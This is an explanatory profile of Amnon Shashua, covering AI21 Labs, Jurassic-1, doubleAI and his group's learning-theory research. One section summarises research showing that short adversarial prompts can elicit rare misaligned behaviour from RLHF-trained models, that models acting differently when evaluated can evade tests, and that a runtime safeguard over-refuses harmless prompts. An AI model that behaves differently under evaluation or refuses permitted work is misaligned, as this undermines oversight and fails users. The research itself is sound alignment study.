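# Amnon Shashua: AI21 Labs, research and public views on AI

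## Shashua, his laboratory and the founding of AI21 Labs (2017–2022)

Amnon Shashua is an Israeli entrepreneur and a professor of computer science at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, where he has held the Sachs Chair since 2007. His first companies grew out of his work in computer vision. In the 1990s he applied his research at CogniTens, which made optical measuring systems, and in 1999 he and Ziv Aviram founded Mobileye on the idea that a single camera and good software could help prevent road accidents. Intel bought Mobileye in 2017 for $15.3 billion, then the largest technology acquisition in Israel's history, according to Calcalist's *From Mobileye to doubleAI and beyond* (2026). Shashua also co-founded OrCam, which makes devices for blind and visually impaired people, in 2010. He moved from images to text with AI21 Labs, which he started with two partners in 2017 and chaired until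 July 2026. That month Mobileye (2026) announced that he would step down as chief executive once the board appointed a successor. He also co-founded doubleAI, a newer AI company.

### What the founders wanted to build

AI21 develops language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text and can then write, answer questions and solve problems. Shashua's partners were Yoav Shoham, an emeritus professor of computer science at Stanford and a former principal scientist at Google, and Ori Goshen, who had founded and sold a data-analytics company.

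Goshen described the founders' reasoning in *Founder Story* (2025), an interview on the website of Pitango, one of AI21's investors. Deep learning had become very good at finding patterns, but the founders thought that AI also had to reason and understand context. They wanted to combine statistical learning with rules-based logic, which Goshen calls neurosymbolic AI. Most of the field was focused on vision, but they chose language because they believed it reflects how people think and decide. Goshen gave this account to an investor eight years later, so it may make the 2017 plan sound more coherent than it was.

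AI21's early research did join a hand-built store of knowledge to a statistical learner, as its founders intended. *SenseBERT*, published by Levine, Lenz and colleagues in 2019, addressed a weakness in language models, which learned from the forms of words even though one form can have several meanings. "Bass", for example, can be a fish, a guitar or a singer. Google's model BERT learned by guessing words hidden from a sentence. AI21's version also had to guess the hidden word's category of meaning, such as food, animal or person. The categories came from WordNet, a dictionary built by experts that sorts word senses into 45 groups. Nobody had to label any sentences, because the model got credit for any category WordNet allowed for the hidden word. Over many sentences about delicious bass, delicious chocolate and delicious pickles, only "food" kept recurring. The larger SenseBERT scored 72.1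 on a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, a modest 2.5 points above the larger BERT. At the turn of 2022 Shoham was still predicting, in *Language models that reason*, that the field would "re-embrace symbolic reasoning" that year.

### Who ran the company

Shoham and Goshen ran AI21 as co-chief executives, while Shashua was its chairman and also ran Mobileye. Mobileye's 2022 prospectus, which Globes quoted in *Intel seeks $3.5b from Mobileye despite sluggish IPO market* (2022), listed the company's dependence on him as a risk and warned investors that he "does not devote his full time and attention to our company". It named his other commitments as AI21, OrCam, a digital bank, a robotics company and his university chair. Some analysts kept asking whether he had taken on too much, a concern he rejected, according to Calcalist.

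Shashua therefore contributed to AI21 through investment, research and his laboratory rather than day-to-day management. When the company had raised $35 million, Globes, in *Shashua's A121 Labs launches NLP model to rival GPT-3*, listed him among its investors, alongside Pitango, TPY Capital and Shlomo Kramer. He was also one of SenseBERT's nine authors. His laboratory probably mattered most. SenseBERT's lead author, Yoav Levine, and co-author Or Sharir also published with Shashua at the Hebrew University, and AI21's largest early model used their theoretical work from there.

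AI21's first product, Wordtune, was less ambitious. Released in 2020, it is a writing assistant that suggests better ways to phrase a text. Goshen told Pitango that Wordtune let the company refine its models and see how people would use them. AI21 also turned towards business customers in 2020, and Calcalist reported that the company had stopped developing Wordtune by early 2026.

### How deep should a language model be?

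The clearest path from Shashua's university group to an AI21 product starts with a question about the Transformer, the type of network behind most modern language models. A Transformer turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The length of each list is the network's width, and the number of layers is its depth. In each layer, an operation called self-attention updates every token's list using the lists of the others. The layers have roughly 12 × depth × width² parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, so a deeper network with the same number of parameters has to be narrower.

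Researchers at OpenAI had concluded in 2020 that the trade-off between depth and width hardly mattered and that total size determined performance. Levine, Wies and colleagues, including Sharir and Shashua, disagreed in *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention* (2020; also titled *Limits to Depth Efficiencies of Self-Attention*). They argued that extra layers help enormously up to a certain depth, which rises only with the logarithm of the network's width.

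Their proof uses a quantity called separation rank, which is defined by dividing the input tokens into two halves. A function has rank 1 if it is one quantity computed from the first half multiplied by another computed from the second. Such a function cannot represent dependencies between the halves. More complicated functions are sums of such products, and their rank is the smallest number of products needed. A network with a high rank can represent complex dependencies between distant parts of a text.

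Each layer's output enters the next layer's computation three times, in roles known as query, key and value, so the mixing of inputs can triple with every layer. Writing L for depth and d for width, Levine and colleagues proved that:

- while L is below log₃ d, the logarithm of the separation rank grows roughly as 3^L, so a shallower network could match a deeper one only with an absurdly large width;
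- once L is above log₃ d, the logarithm of the rank grows roughly as L × d, and adding layers has no special advantage over widening.

Extra depth stops helping because self-attention combines inputs so well that it quickly uses up the capacity the network's width provides.

The theorem covers a stripped-down network without several standard components, and its constants cannot be used as a design rule. For GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2020, log₃ of the width is less than nine, while the model has 96 layers. So the group trained ordinary Transformers of 6 to 48 layers, with up to about 600 million parameters, and looked for the width at which each depth began to perform worse than the next depth tested. These widths fell very close to the predicted exponential curve, with the natural logarithm of the width equal to about 5.04 + 0.0555 × depth. On that curve,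 doubling the width supports only about twelve more layers. Networks too deep for their size also did worse than shallower ones, whereas the theory had implied only that they would do no better.

Extrapolated to GPT-3's size, the curve gave a best depth of about 80 layers. A 96-layer network would have needed over a trillion parameters to justify its depth. This extrapolation went far beyond the evidence, since GPT-3 was nearly 300 times larger than any network the group had trained.

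### Jurassic-1

In August 2021 AI21 released Jurassic-1, a pair of language models. The larger, J1-Jumbo, had 178 billion parameters. Lieber, Sharir and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Jurassic-1* that they had designed J1-Jumbo "in light of" the depth-to-width theory and wanted to test it. They settled on 76 layers because of hardware constraints, such as the need to divide the layers into equal stages across many processors.

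| | GPT-3 | Best shape by Levine and colleagues' fit | J1-Jumbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers (depth) | 96 | 80 | 76 |
| Width | 12,288 | 13,500 | 13,824 |
| Total parameters | 175 billion | 175 billion | 178 billion |

By the parameter formula, the layers of J1-Jumbo and GPT-3 each contain about 174 billion parameters, so J1-Jumbo is in effect a shallower, wider GPT-3. AI21 did not apply the theory to its smaller model, J1-Large, which kept the 32 layers and the width of 4,096 that OpenAI had used at that size, although the optimal depth under the fit was 54 layers.

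The new shape made the model faster. A processor can compute the numbers within a layer at the same time, but must go through the layers in order. On the same hardware, Lieber and colleagues measured speed gains of 1.5% per training step, 7% when processing inputs in batches and up to 23% when generating text. It is much less clear whether the shape also made the model better. On ten tests without examples in the prompt, J1-Jumbo and GPT-3 both averaged 66.7%. J1-Jumbo predicted text more accurately on 16 of 19 collections of documents, but the models also differed in training data and vocabulary, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of depth.

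The vocabulary was the larger practical change. J1-Jumbo's had about 256,000 tokens, compared with GPT-3's 50,000, and included whole phrases such as "bank accounts" and "Higgs boson". The model could therefore represent the same English text with 28% fewer tokens. AI21 estimated that the vocabulary and the change of shape together made the model nearly 1.8 times as fast at processing a query.

Shorter encodings also left more room in the prompt for in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. A user who wants questions sorted by type can paste in several dozen sorted questions followed by a new one, and the model continues the pattern. On two classification tasks, J1-Large's accuracy improved when it was given more examples than could fit in GPT-3's prompt.

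AI21 sold access through a website, AI21 Studio, that was open to anyone while OpenAI kept GPT-3 in a closed test, as VentureBeat noted in *Stuck in GPT-3's waitlist*. AI21 then had 60 employees, and Shoham presented the release as a way for students, artists and publishers to build what only large laboratories could build before. A forum post at the time, *New GPT-3 competitor*, pointed out that the model was barely larger than GPT-3, although earlier trends had suggested that a successor would be at least ten times larger. AI21 declined to tell VentureBeat what it had done about bias or whether outsiders could audit the models before launch, according to *AI21 Labs trains a massive language model to rival OpenAI's GPT-3*. AI21 acknowledged in its white paper that Jurassic-1 repeated stereotypes from its training text, such as associating doctors with "he" and nurses with "she".

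Jurassic-1 also differed from the founders' original idea because it had no symbolic reasoning component. Lieber and colleagues called the models a baseline and wrote that real advances would need more than scale, though they conceded that "size does matter".

### Learning in steps

Shashua's group meanwhile worked on the weakness that had motivated the company. In 2022 even the largest language models did badly on questions that take several steps. DeepMind's Gopher scored 61% on a test of implicit multi-step reasoning, where people score about 87%. Several teams had found that models learned better when their training examples included the intermediate steps as well as the answer. In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022), Wies, Levine and Shashua set out to prove why.

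In their main example, someone secretly chooses four positions in a string of eight zeros and ones, and a learner must say whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even. A learner that sees only strings and answers gets almost no guidance, because a guess that includes three of the four correct positions does no better than chance. The number of possible choices also grows rapidly as the string gets longer.

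Each training example can also include the working. It then contains, in order, the string, the odd-or-even result for the first pair of secret positions, the result for the second pair, and the answer, which follows from those two results. Each step depends on only two earlier symbols, and a network can learn it easily. The steps form a reasoning chain, in which each step builds on earlier ones and leads to an answer.

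Mistakes could accumulate, because the network trains with the correct earlier steps but in use has to build on its own. Wies and colleagues proved that the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the individual steps. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in 10,000 at each, the answer is wrong at most 1% of the time.

The rest of the argument uses the standard of success from "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. PAC learning is a theory of how many examples guarantee a small error with high probability. A task is efficiently learnable if the examples and computation required grow only polynomially with the problem's size, for instance with its square or cube. The bit puzzle meets this standard when the steps are supplied. Without them, ordinary gradient descent (the gradual adjustment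 of weights to reduce error) stays close to chance accuracy unless the number of updates grows exponentially with the length of the string.

The result extends to every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Any such problem can be written as a circuit of simple logic gates, and the output of each gate can serve as one step. Under standard assumptions from cryptography, no efficient learner can learn some of these problems from questions and answers alone.

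The proof concerns an older and simpler kind of network, so the group also tried the puzzle on a Transformer the size of BERT. The model learned the 32-bit version easily with intermediate steps, but without them it had not learned it after more than two million training updates.

The result's relevance to real tasks depends on where the steps come from. In the general theorem, the learner receives a complete record of the computation, which is close to being given the algorithm. Wies and colleagues left open whether a few steps would be enough and which practical tasks need decomposing at all. Leading models now generate their own reasoning chains, which developers reinforce largely by checking final answers, and they solve many multi-step problems that looked practically unlearnable in 2022.

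The same three researchers then studied in-context learning, which was already in commercial use without a good theory behind it. It is surprising that solved examples in a prompt help, because such prompts look unlike ordinary text and the model's weights do not change. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) gave the first PAC-style guarantee with a finite number of examples. It assumed that the training text is a mixture of many hidden tasks, each common enough to be learned and distinct enough to be told apart. Examples in the prompt then make the right task increasingly probable relative to the others, and the number required grows only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks. On this account the model mostly recognises a task that it has already learned, which fits earlier experiments in which replacing the correct labels in a prompt with random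 ones barely hurt performance. But the guarantee covers only tasks that were part of the training mixture.

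## Chairman during the language-model boom (2023–2024)

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, investors soon put billions of dollars into companies that could build language models. On 30 August 2023, AI21 Labs (2023) announced that it had raised $155 million at a valuation of $1.4 billion. Its previous round raised $64 million at a valuation of $664 million, according to CTech's *AI21 Labs riding GenAI wave with $155 million Series C*. The investors in the new round included Shashua himself, Google, Nvidia, and funds such as Pitango and Walden Catalyst. In November, Comcast Ventures and Intel Capital, the investment arm of Mobileye's parent company, joined at the same valuation. They and others brought the round to $208 million, CTech reported.

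AI21's valuation was high relative to its revenue. Globes' *Amnon Shashua*, an interview from 1 September 2023, cited revenue of $20 million in 2022 and a forecast of $50 million for 2023, which put the valuation at 28 times the forecast. Shashua denied that this was a bubble and called the valuation fair, unlike the "crazy" ones of 2021. His co-founder Yoav Shoham called AI "a funding bubble" in a CTech headline of January 2024, but he was contrasting AI with a decline in the rest of the technology sector and may have meant only that AI was escaping it.

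### The "Mobileye of AI"

The Globes interviewer asked Shashua whether Israel had missed the AI revolution, since foreign developers had raised far more money. He replied that people could have said the same about the car industry when Mobileye began, but Mobileye grew and many Israeli automotive technology companies followed. "AI21 is the Mobileye of AI," he said, and he expected its success to lead to more Israeli AI companies in the same way.

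Shashua counted OpenAI, Cohere and Anthropic among the few other companies able to build such models. He thought AI21 could win business customers with an assistant that worked inside a company's chat software, understood complicated requests and combined information from several sources. The language model would be only one component of this assistant, and he did not argue that AI21 would build a better general model than its competitors. AI21 would also stay independent of any single technology giant, whereas OpenAI had tied itself to Microsoft and Cohere to Oracle. Amazon was going to distribute AI21's models, and Google was working with AI21 on databases.

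He also said that AI21 was more careful with customers' data and had greatly reduced "hallucinations", false statements presented as fact, partly by connecting its model to outside collections of documents. These arguments were weaker, because any rival could also connect a model to documents, and the customer he cited as evidence of AI21's security was One Zero, a digital bank in which he had invested. He said that the bank had chosen AI21 without his involvement.

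Two weeks later he gave a more technical reason to think that size was not everything. *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2023), written with Mobileye's chief technology officer, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, argued against Tesla's plan to drive cars with a single large neural network. It pointed out that small models trained for one task were beating much larger ones, and that good data and design might matter far more than quantity. In May 2024, *Autonomous decisions* (Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, 2024) added that ChatGPT itself no longer relied on one network. When a user asked it to multiply 3,456 by 3,678, it wrote a short program to do the calculation. This is a good argument for building systems out of parts, but it gives little reason to expect AI21 to succeed, because OpenAI was evidently doing the same thing with a stronger central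 model.

### How the comparison fared

AI21's main technical answer to its larger rivals was Jamba, a model launched in 2024 that combines the Transformer with another type of network that handles long texts more efficiently. An August upgrade, aimed at businesses with long documents, added support for Hebrew and Arabic. That month Jamba was missing from a widely used ranking of the 100 leading chatbot models, although Globes' *Amnon Shashua's AI empire comes up against Big Tech* suggested this was because AI21 had released only a test version.

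Globes also reported that AI21, like its competitors, was unprofitable and would need hundreds of millions of dollars more to keep up. It compared AI21's latest funding round of about $200 million with $650 million for the French developer Mistral and $1.3 billion for Anthropic. Shahar Cohen, the chief executive of Lucid Capital, told the newspaper that an AI model keeps about as long as "a dairy product in August", because a better and cheaper one appears within months. He expected medium-sized developers such as AI21 to eventually be sold.

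The comparison between AI21 and Mobileye is weakest on timing. In Cohen's account of its success, Mobileye had invested in its technology long before the giants saw the opportunity, whereas AI21 released its first large model a year after GPT-3 and competed with the giants from the start. By 2024 even Mobileye's lead was in doubt, as Nvidia and Qualcomm moved into its market. Its shares had fallen 63% that year, and it was worth about $12 billion, less than Intel had paid for it in 2017.

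In February 2024 Shashua said that OrCam, another of his companies, had almost no effective competition. By August OrCam had closed the division that made its reading glasses, which sold for over $4,000, because Google and OpenAI now offered many of the same functions free on a phone.

At the end of 2024 AI21 was still independent, with its own models and about $336 million raised in total. That was an achievement for an Israeli developer, but not yet the kind of success that could start an industry. Other Israeli companies, such as Lightricks and D-ID, were selling generative AI, but both had existed before AI21 released a large model. In September 2023 Globes had called AI21 the only company in Israel developing a large language model. Shashua's forecast did not require others to build them, since he said in the same interview that the field did not need many companies doing so. He expected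 the new companies to supply the rest of the industry.

### A "glass ceiling"

While promoting AI21, Shashua said in the September 2023 interview that its core technology, language models, had "a glass ceiling". He said they could help with many tasks but could not invent the theory of relativity or differential calculus, because nobody had trained them in the kind of abstraction this requires. He called that "the next stage of AI". He had founded doubleAI the month before, according to Globes' *Amnon Shashua's AA-I unveils new approach to AI*.

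On 12 September he repeated the point in a lecture at Shanghai Jiaotong University, saying that language models had become better at reasoning but still struggled to abstract from data. Mobileye's *Shanghai Jiaotong University Names Prof. Amnon Shashua Honorary Professor* (2023) summarised his view that abstraction did not look like a natural next step and might need more substantial breakthroughs.

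By the following summer he sounded more optimistic. He spoke at AI Week, held on 26–27 June 2024 according to Tel Aviv University's *Standing Still Is Not an Option When It Comes to AI* (2024). Yudilevich's *Why Israel Needs to Boost Investment in AI* quoted him as saying it was "not unlikely" that a model with the current architecture could become a "great problem solver" in hard science, "despite massive overfitting" (fitting the training examples so closely that performance suffers on new ones). This looks like a change of mind, but the evidence is a single sentence, reported months later. At a symposium that year he still "posed critical questions" about relying on language models, according to the Weizmann Institute's *2024 Symposium in memory of Prof. Haim Garty*. Language models have since produced original mathematics, which fits the more optimistic view better.

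Shashua made his clearest forecast in *Amnon Shashua*, a February 2024 interview in The Jerusalem Post. He said that within five to ten years, some AIs could be great scientists, mathematicians and physicists, and humanity could go from having one Einstein to having millions. A team of five was already working with him on this. He was not forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as capable as people across most intellectual tasks. He is not known to have defined AGI or given a date for it before December 2024.

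Shashua told the Jerusalem Post that society's biggest challenge was a shortage of highly skilled experts, and that pairing them with machines could make them far more productive. He said AI would replace some jobs but also make people's work more interesting. In his statements from 2023 and 2024, he did not estimate how many jobs would be lost or how much economies would grow, and he did not discuss wages or who would receive the gains.

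### What examples in a prompt can teach

Meanwhile, Shashua's university group was studying what prompts can elicit from a model with fixed weights. This matters to any company selling access to a finished model, because its customers rely on prompts to adapt the model to their work.

Wies and colleagues gave a precise version of the PAC standard for in-context learning. Suppose a user will accept an error rate up to ε above the best achievable, and a probability δ that the method fails. A family of tasks is in-context learnable if enough training text and enough examples in the prompt bring the model's error rate within ε of the best achievable, with probability at least 1 − δ. The same frozen model must do this for every task in the family.

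Besides a mixture of tasks that are common and distinct enough, their guarantee has four further conditions:

- Training has given the model a close approximation of the probabilities in its training text.
- Within a task, passages separated by a line break are almost independent of each other.
- Every token always has some minimum probability.
- The right answer is clearly more probable than the alternatives.

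The wrong tasks then lose weight exponentially as the user adds examples.

The tasks must differ greatly, because the required difference depends on the minimum probability of a token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that minimum cannot exceed one in 50,000, so a typical example must be more than 50,000 times as likely under the right task as under any other. Long examples of very different tasks could meet this requirement. Sorting film reviews and sorting restaurant reviews are probably too similar, although a model that confused the two might still give the right answers.

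Later theory suggests that prompts have limits. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) considers an ideal predictor trained on coins of every possible bias. A prompt can make it predict as if the coin had one particular bias, but, apart from special cases, no prompt can make it predict as if exactly two biases were possible. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) proves more generally that, for any prompted system with limited capacity, there are families of tasks on which no permitted prompt can eliminate the error, even with unlimited data.

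These results are compatible with the 2023 guarantee, which covers only tasks from the training mixture, but they do not establish Shashua's glass ceiling. Wies and colleagues acknowledged that in experiments models had learned some new tasks from prompts, and left open how to extend the theory to such cases.

### Rare behaviour is not removed behaviour

If a prompt can pick out a useful task from a mixture, it might also pick out a harmful behaviour. Wolf, Avnery, Wies, Shashua and Levine (by then at AI21) applied the earlier reasoning to this problem in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023). Alignment here means adjusting a model so that it is useful and harmless. The usual method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and further training favours the kinds they prefer.

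The paper treats a model as a mixture of a badly behaved part, with weight α, and a well-behaved part, with weight 1 − α. Each sentence has a score from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good. A well-aligned model has a tiny α, so it rarely behaves badly without a prompt. But a prompt changes the two weights, just as examples change the weights of tasks.

The theorem needs α to be above zero. It also assumes that the bad part's average score is never above some negative number γ, whatever the prompt, and that the two parts remain distinguishable by at least β per sentence on a logarithmic scale. Then, for any small ε, some prompt exists after which the whole model's average score is below γ + ε. The number of sentences required is at most

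(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4).

Wolf and colleagues estimated from experiments with Meta's Llama models that ln(1/α) could be between 18 and 30, and β between 5 and 20. With ln(1/α) = 18, β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the bound is (18 + 2.3 + 1.4)/5, or about 4.3, so five sentences are enough. The table gives the bound at both ends of the estimated ranges.

| Weight of the bad part (α) | Bound if β = 5 | Bound if β = 20 |
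|---|---|---|
| About 1 in 66 million | 4.3 sentences | 1.1 sentences |
| About 1 in 11 trillion | 6.7 sentences | 1.7 sentences |

Because the bound depends on the logarithm of α, making the bad part about 160,000 times rarer adds at most 2.4 sentences to it. The bound becomes infinite only if α is zero. In the theory, generating 100 answers and choosing the best-behaved one also adds little, less than one sentence when β is 5. Fixed instructions placed before the user's text help more, since the bound grows in proportion to their length.

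Wolf and colleagues also found that β was about five times larger in the RLHF-trained model than in the original. They therefore conjectured that RLHF may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out.

The assumption that a model is a mixture is easy to meet, because any probability distribution can be written as a sum of parts. It is harder to show that a real model contains a part that behaves badly after every possible prompt and stays distinguishable from the rest however long the text becomes. Nobody can extract such a part, so the group measured separately trained stand-ins. The behaviours it tested were fairly mild, such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration. Llama 2's chat model did change at about the predicted length, roughly three sentences, though some of its answers still showed attempts to avoid the bad behaviour. The theorem concerns only the next sentence,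 while many serious harms would require a long and competent answer.

Research from 2026 mostly supports the distinction between making a behaviour rare and removing it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) analyses a trade-off central to much alignment training, between earning a high reward and staying close to the original model. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by a positive number, so it can make an answer extremely rare but never impossible. Testing may not show whether a developer has gone further and removed a behaviour. According to *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), a finite set of tests may fail to identify a model's real tendencies if its behaviour depends on signs that someone is evaluating it.

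The theorem does not cover safeguards that intervene while a model is running, and Wolf and colleagues recommended work on these. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) describes one that blends a safer model's predictions into the start of each answer. On two small models, it raised safety scores by 51 to 77 percentage points for plain harmful requests, but by only 2 to 6 points for more adversarial ones. It also refused about 20% of the harmless prompts in one difficult test. None of these studies measures α or β in a leading 2026 model, so the estimate of a few sentences should not be applied to such models.

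### Risk and regulation

Shashua made a broader claim than the theorem supports. In the February 2024 interview, he asked whether anyone could guarantee that a machine would stay aligned with human values. "Research shows that you cannot guarantee that," he said, adding that a very intelligent machine could find ways to overcome those values. The theorem is about what a user's text can bring out of a model and does not show that a model will work against its own values. Shashua held to his view in a 2025 Time profile that Madan reposted, saying that alignment would be "managed" rather than solved.

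His example in the Jerusalem Post involved another problem, a badly chosen goal. A company tells a system to make a chatbot's users happier. The system finds that less intelligent people seem happier, so it encourages users to skip studying and go out instead. He said humanity might not notice until a generation had grown up less intelligent.

Even so, he thought it was too early for new regulation or even for concern, because machines of that kind did not yet exist. He believed regulation should follow technology, and that if the United States restricted a future technology and China did not, China might be the first to automate great scientists. His own example is a good argument against waiting, since the harm it describes becomes visible only after it has affected a generation. By contrast, Ori Goshen, AI21's other chief executive, wrote in an article for CTech that month that AI's risks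 were "not going away" and that some would probably increase.

At AI Week, Shashua proposed one precaution, which was to limit the length of conversations between humans and machines. This fits the theorem, in which a better-aligned model takes a longer prompt to misalign, and Wolf and colleagues had noted that length limits could help in theory. But they estimated that a safe limit might have to be shorter than seven sentences, or even two, which would make most assistants useless. Shashua returned to the subject on 29 September 2024 in a lecture, "The Excitement and Danger in Modern AI", listed in the Israel Academy of Sciences and Humanities' *2024 Adams Seminar Invitation* (2024), but no text of it appears to be public.

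In the 2023 Globes interview, Shashua asked the Israeli government to provide technology education from elementary school. He also asked for 100 to 200 million shekels a year to help high-tech companies buy cloud-based AI services of the kind AI21 was selling.

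## The case for expert intelligence over general intelligence (December 2024 to mid-2026)

Accounts of when Shashua founded doubleAI differ slightly. Globes gives August 2023 and Calcalist late 2023. Shashua told a conference in September 2024 that he had started an AI company ten months earlier, but he did not name it.

Most of the founding team had worked with Shashua before. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Mobileye's chief technology officer, took the same post at doubleAI, with Shashua as chief executive. Levine and Sharir came from AI21, where they had been among the people behind its early research and where Shashua was still chairman. Noam Wies, another member of Shashua's university group, had worked on algorithms at OrCam. Globes also listed Nati Linial, a professor, and Gal Beniamini as members of the team. The theoretical work of Shashua's laboratory continued at doubleAI.

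By December 2024 doubleAI had raised tens of millions of dollars, according to industry estimates that Globes reported. It had also joined an Amazon programme that gave each startup $1 million and access to fast AI processors. By March 2026 it had raised a $200 million Series A round from investors including Nvidia, according to doubleAI.

### Expertise without generality

In December 2024, Shalev-Shwartz, Shashua and colleagues published *Artificial Expert Intelligence through PAC-reasoning*, which described what the company wanted to build. They used "artificial expert intelligence" (AEI) to mean AI that matches or beats top experts in one field while keeping its error rate under control. They contrasted AEI with AGI and argued that generality is neither necessary nor sufficient for intelligence.

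They used a definition from the AI researcher François Chollet, who measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. They took this to mean that an intelligent system must learn during use, not only during training. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 searched for answers during use, but training had already fixed how they proposed and judged each step. The group concluded that these models lacked intelligence just as the game-playing program AlphaZero did, despite their much wider range of skills, so generality was not sufficient for intelligence. They argued that it was not necessary either, because humanity's greatest achievements often come from people with deep expertise in a narrow field.

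The argument that generality is unnecessary is the weaker of the two. A great physicist may know little outside physics, but became an expert by using a general ability to learn. The history of science suggests that a useful AI need not know every field, but it does not show that an AI can become an expert without general intelligence.

In September 2024 Shashua had also justified the money going into the AI industry by saying there were signs that "a broad intelligence" would develop "somewhere just around the corner". He could expect general intelligence and still think expertise mattered more, but the paper gave investors a different reason to back doubleAI.

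### Why long chains fail

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought that general reasoning systems lacked precision, the ability to separate correct statements from incorrect ones. Unlike a chess program, which can consider only legal moves, a language model working on an open question can assert something false and then reason from it.

If every step in a reasoning chain has the same chance ε of being wrong, a chain of k steps succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^k, or about exp(−kε). If ε is 0.01, a chain of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time, and a chain of 500 steps less than 1% of the time. Wies, Levine and Shashua had already put a limit on how fast such errors accumulate in their 2022 work on learning in steps. The new complaint was that ε stays fixed once training ends, so a user with a harder problem cannot get more reliable steps.

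Formal logic avoids this problem by making every step certain, but it works only in areas with complete rules, such as theorem proving. The group proposed imitating the scientific method instead. Their reasoner would test each step on as many examples as needed to make ε small enough for the length of the chain.

They called this "System 3", extending the division of human thought into a fast, instinctive System 1 and a slower, reflective System 2. In their version, System 1 is a language model's immediate answer, System 2 is the search that reasoning models carry out, and System 3 adds a guarantee of precision.

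The formula gives exponential decay because it assumes that every mistake is fatal. A reasoner that notices its mistakes and goes back can do much better, and Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz explored that possibility the following year.

### PAC reasoning

The group's method, PAC reasoning, adapts the PAC learning theory that Shashua's laboratory had used before. The aim is to find a function g that correctly answers any problem of a certain kind, such as a program that plans delivery routes. The reasoner can draw sample problems at random but has no answer key. It builds g from smaller functions, each of which uses the outputs of earlier ones. This takes four components:

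- An actor proposes candidates for the next small function.
- An example validator, which the actor supplies with each candidate, checks whether the candidate's output is correct for a particular input.
- A critic runs the candidates on the sample problems and keeps only those that pass every check.
- A decomposition oracle judges the overall plan: if every small function did its job, would the result solve the original problem?

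If the search fails, the system should answer "I don't know", as an expert would.

The guarantee rests on a simple fact. If a candidate fails on more than a fraction ε of problems, its chance of passing m random checks is at most (1 − ε)^m, which soon becomes tiny. For a whole chain, Theorem 1 requires the critic to use at least this many sample problems:

m ≥ ln(|P| × k_max / δ) × 2k_max / ε

Here |P| is the number of candidates at each step, k_max is the maximum chain length, ε is the permitted error rate of the final answer, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With 1,000 candidates, 100 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, m is about 29,000. Half of the permitted error is reserved for the oracle, so each step may be wrong on only one problem in 2,000. A thousand times as many candidates raises m only to about 43,000, but doubling the chain length slightly more than doubles m.

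The proof assumes that the candidates at each step do not depend on the sample problems. In a real search they do, because the actor builds on whichever earlier candidates passed. Drawing new sample problems at every step would deal with this, but would require more of them.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also described a version for writing software from the top down, where a programmer might write a sorting program before the "merge" function it calls. The actor supplies a slow but correct reference implementation of each helper function, so the critic can test the main program before the efficient helpers exist. The theorem then needs no decomposition oracle, and the number of samples in the example falls to about 14,500. The group noted that language models were already fairly good at writing slow reference implementations.

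The guarantee is only as good as the validators and the oracle, which the group left to researchers in each field to provide. The group suggested using experiments for natural science. For algorithms, a validator could use brute-force calculation or small cases, and checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. The group acknowledged that poorly understood fields would be difficult.

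The actor also writes its own validators, and if one is bad, only the oracle can keep the error out of the final answer. The theorem assumes that oracle, and with it much of what people mean by expert judgement. The guarantee also covers a large population of similar problems. Software can easily run 29,000 checks, but few laboratories could run 29,000 experiments for each step. Relativity, which Shashua gave in 2023 as an example of what language models could not invent, was a single problem with no such population to sample.

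### The Diligent Learner

In July 2025, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2025), in *From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence*, assumed a validator was available and asked how a model could learn to find the right steps. They wrote that even the most advanced reasoning models performed sharply worse beyond a certain level of difficulty and often failed completely. They blamed the training methods, because textbooks and other sources print finished solutions and leave out the dead ends.

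They illustrated this with a proof that no positive whole numbers a, b and c with no common factors satisfy a² + b² = 6c². A solver might first compare the sizes of the two sides and get stuck, then try remainders after division by 2, which don't help because a and b could both be odd. Remainders after division by 3 prove the result. A square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1, and a and b cannot both be multiples of 3, so the left side leaves 1 or 2 while the right side leaves 0. A textbook would normally print only this last attempt.

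Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argued that the main existing methods could fail even on problems that another method could learn:

- In supervised fine-tuning, a model imitates finished solutions. It always sees correct earlier steps, so it never learns to recover from its own mistakes. They constructed a puzzle with a very hard first step and easy later ones, on which a model would look almost perfect in training but give the wrong answer about half the time in use. If n such puzzles are joined together, its accuracy falls to about 1 in 2^n.
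- Reinforcement learning rewards the attempts that end in a correct answer. On a long problem every attempt may fail, and then there is nothing to reinforce.
- Tree search explores several possible continuations. A broad search has to keep exponentially many unfinished attempts if mistakes become visible only later. The standard deep search goes back one step at a time, even when the whole approach is wrong. Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo, learns little if almost none of its trial runs reach a correct answer.

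Their alternative, the Diligent Learner, follows one line of reasoning in depth. When it detects that it has gone wrong, it selects the earlier step to return to. Training starts at the end of known solutions, so the model learns to supply the last step, then the last two, and so on. Its failed attempts become examples of when to turn back and how far. At each stage it can already complete the rest of the solution, which keeps the search from growing exponentially.

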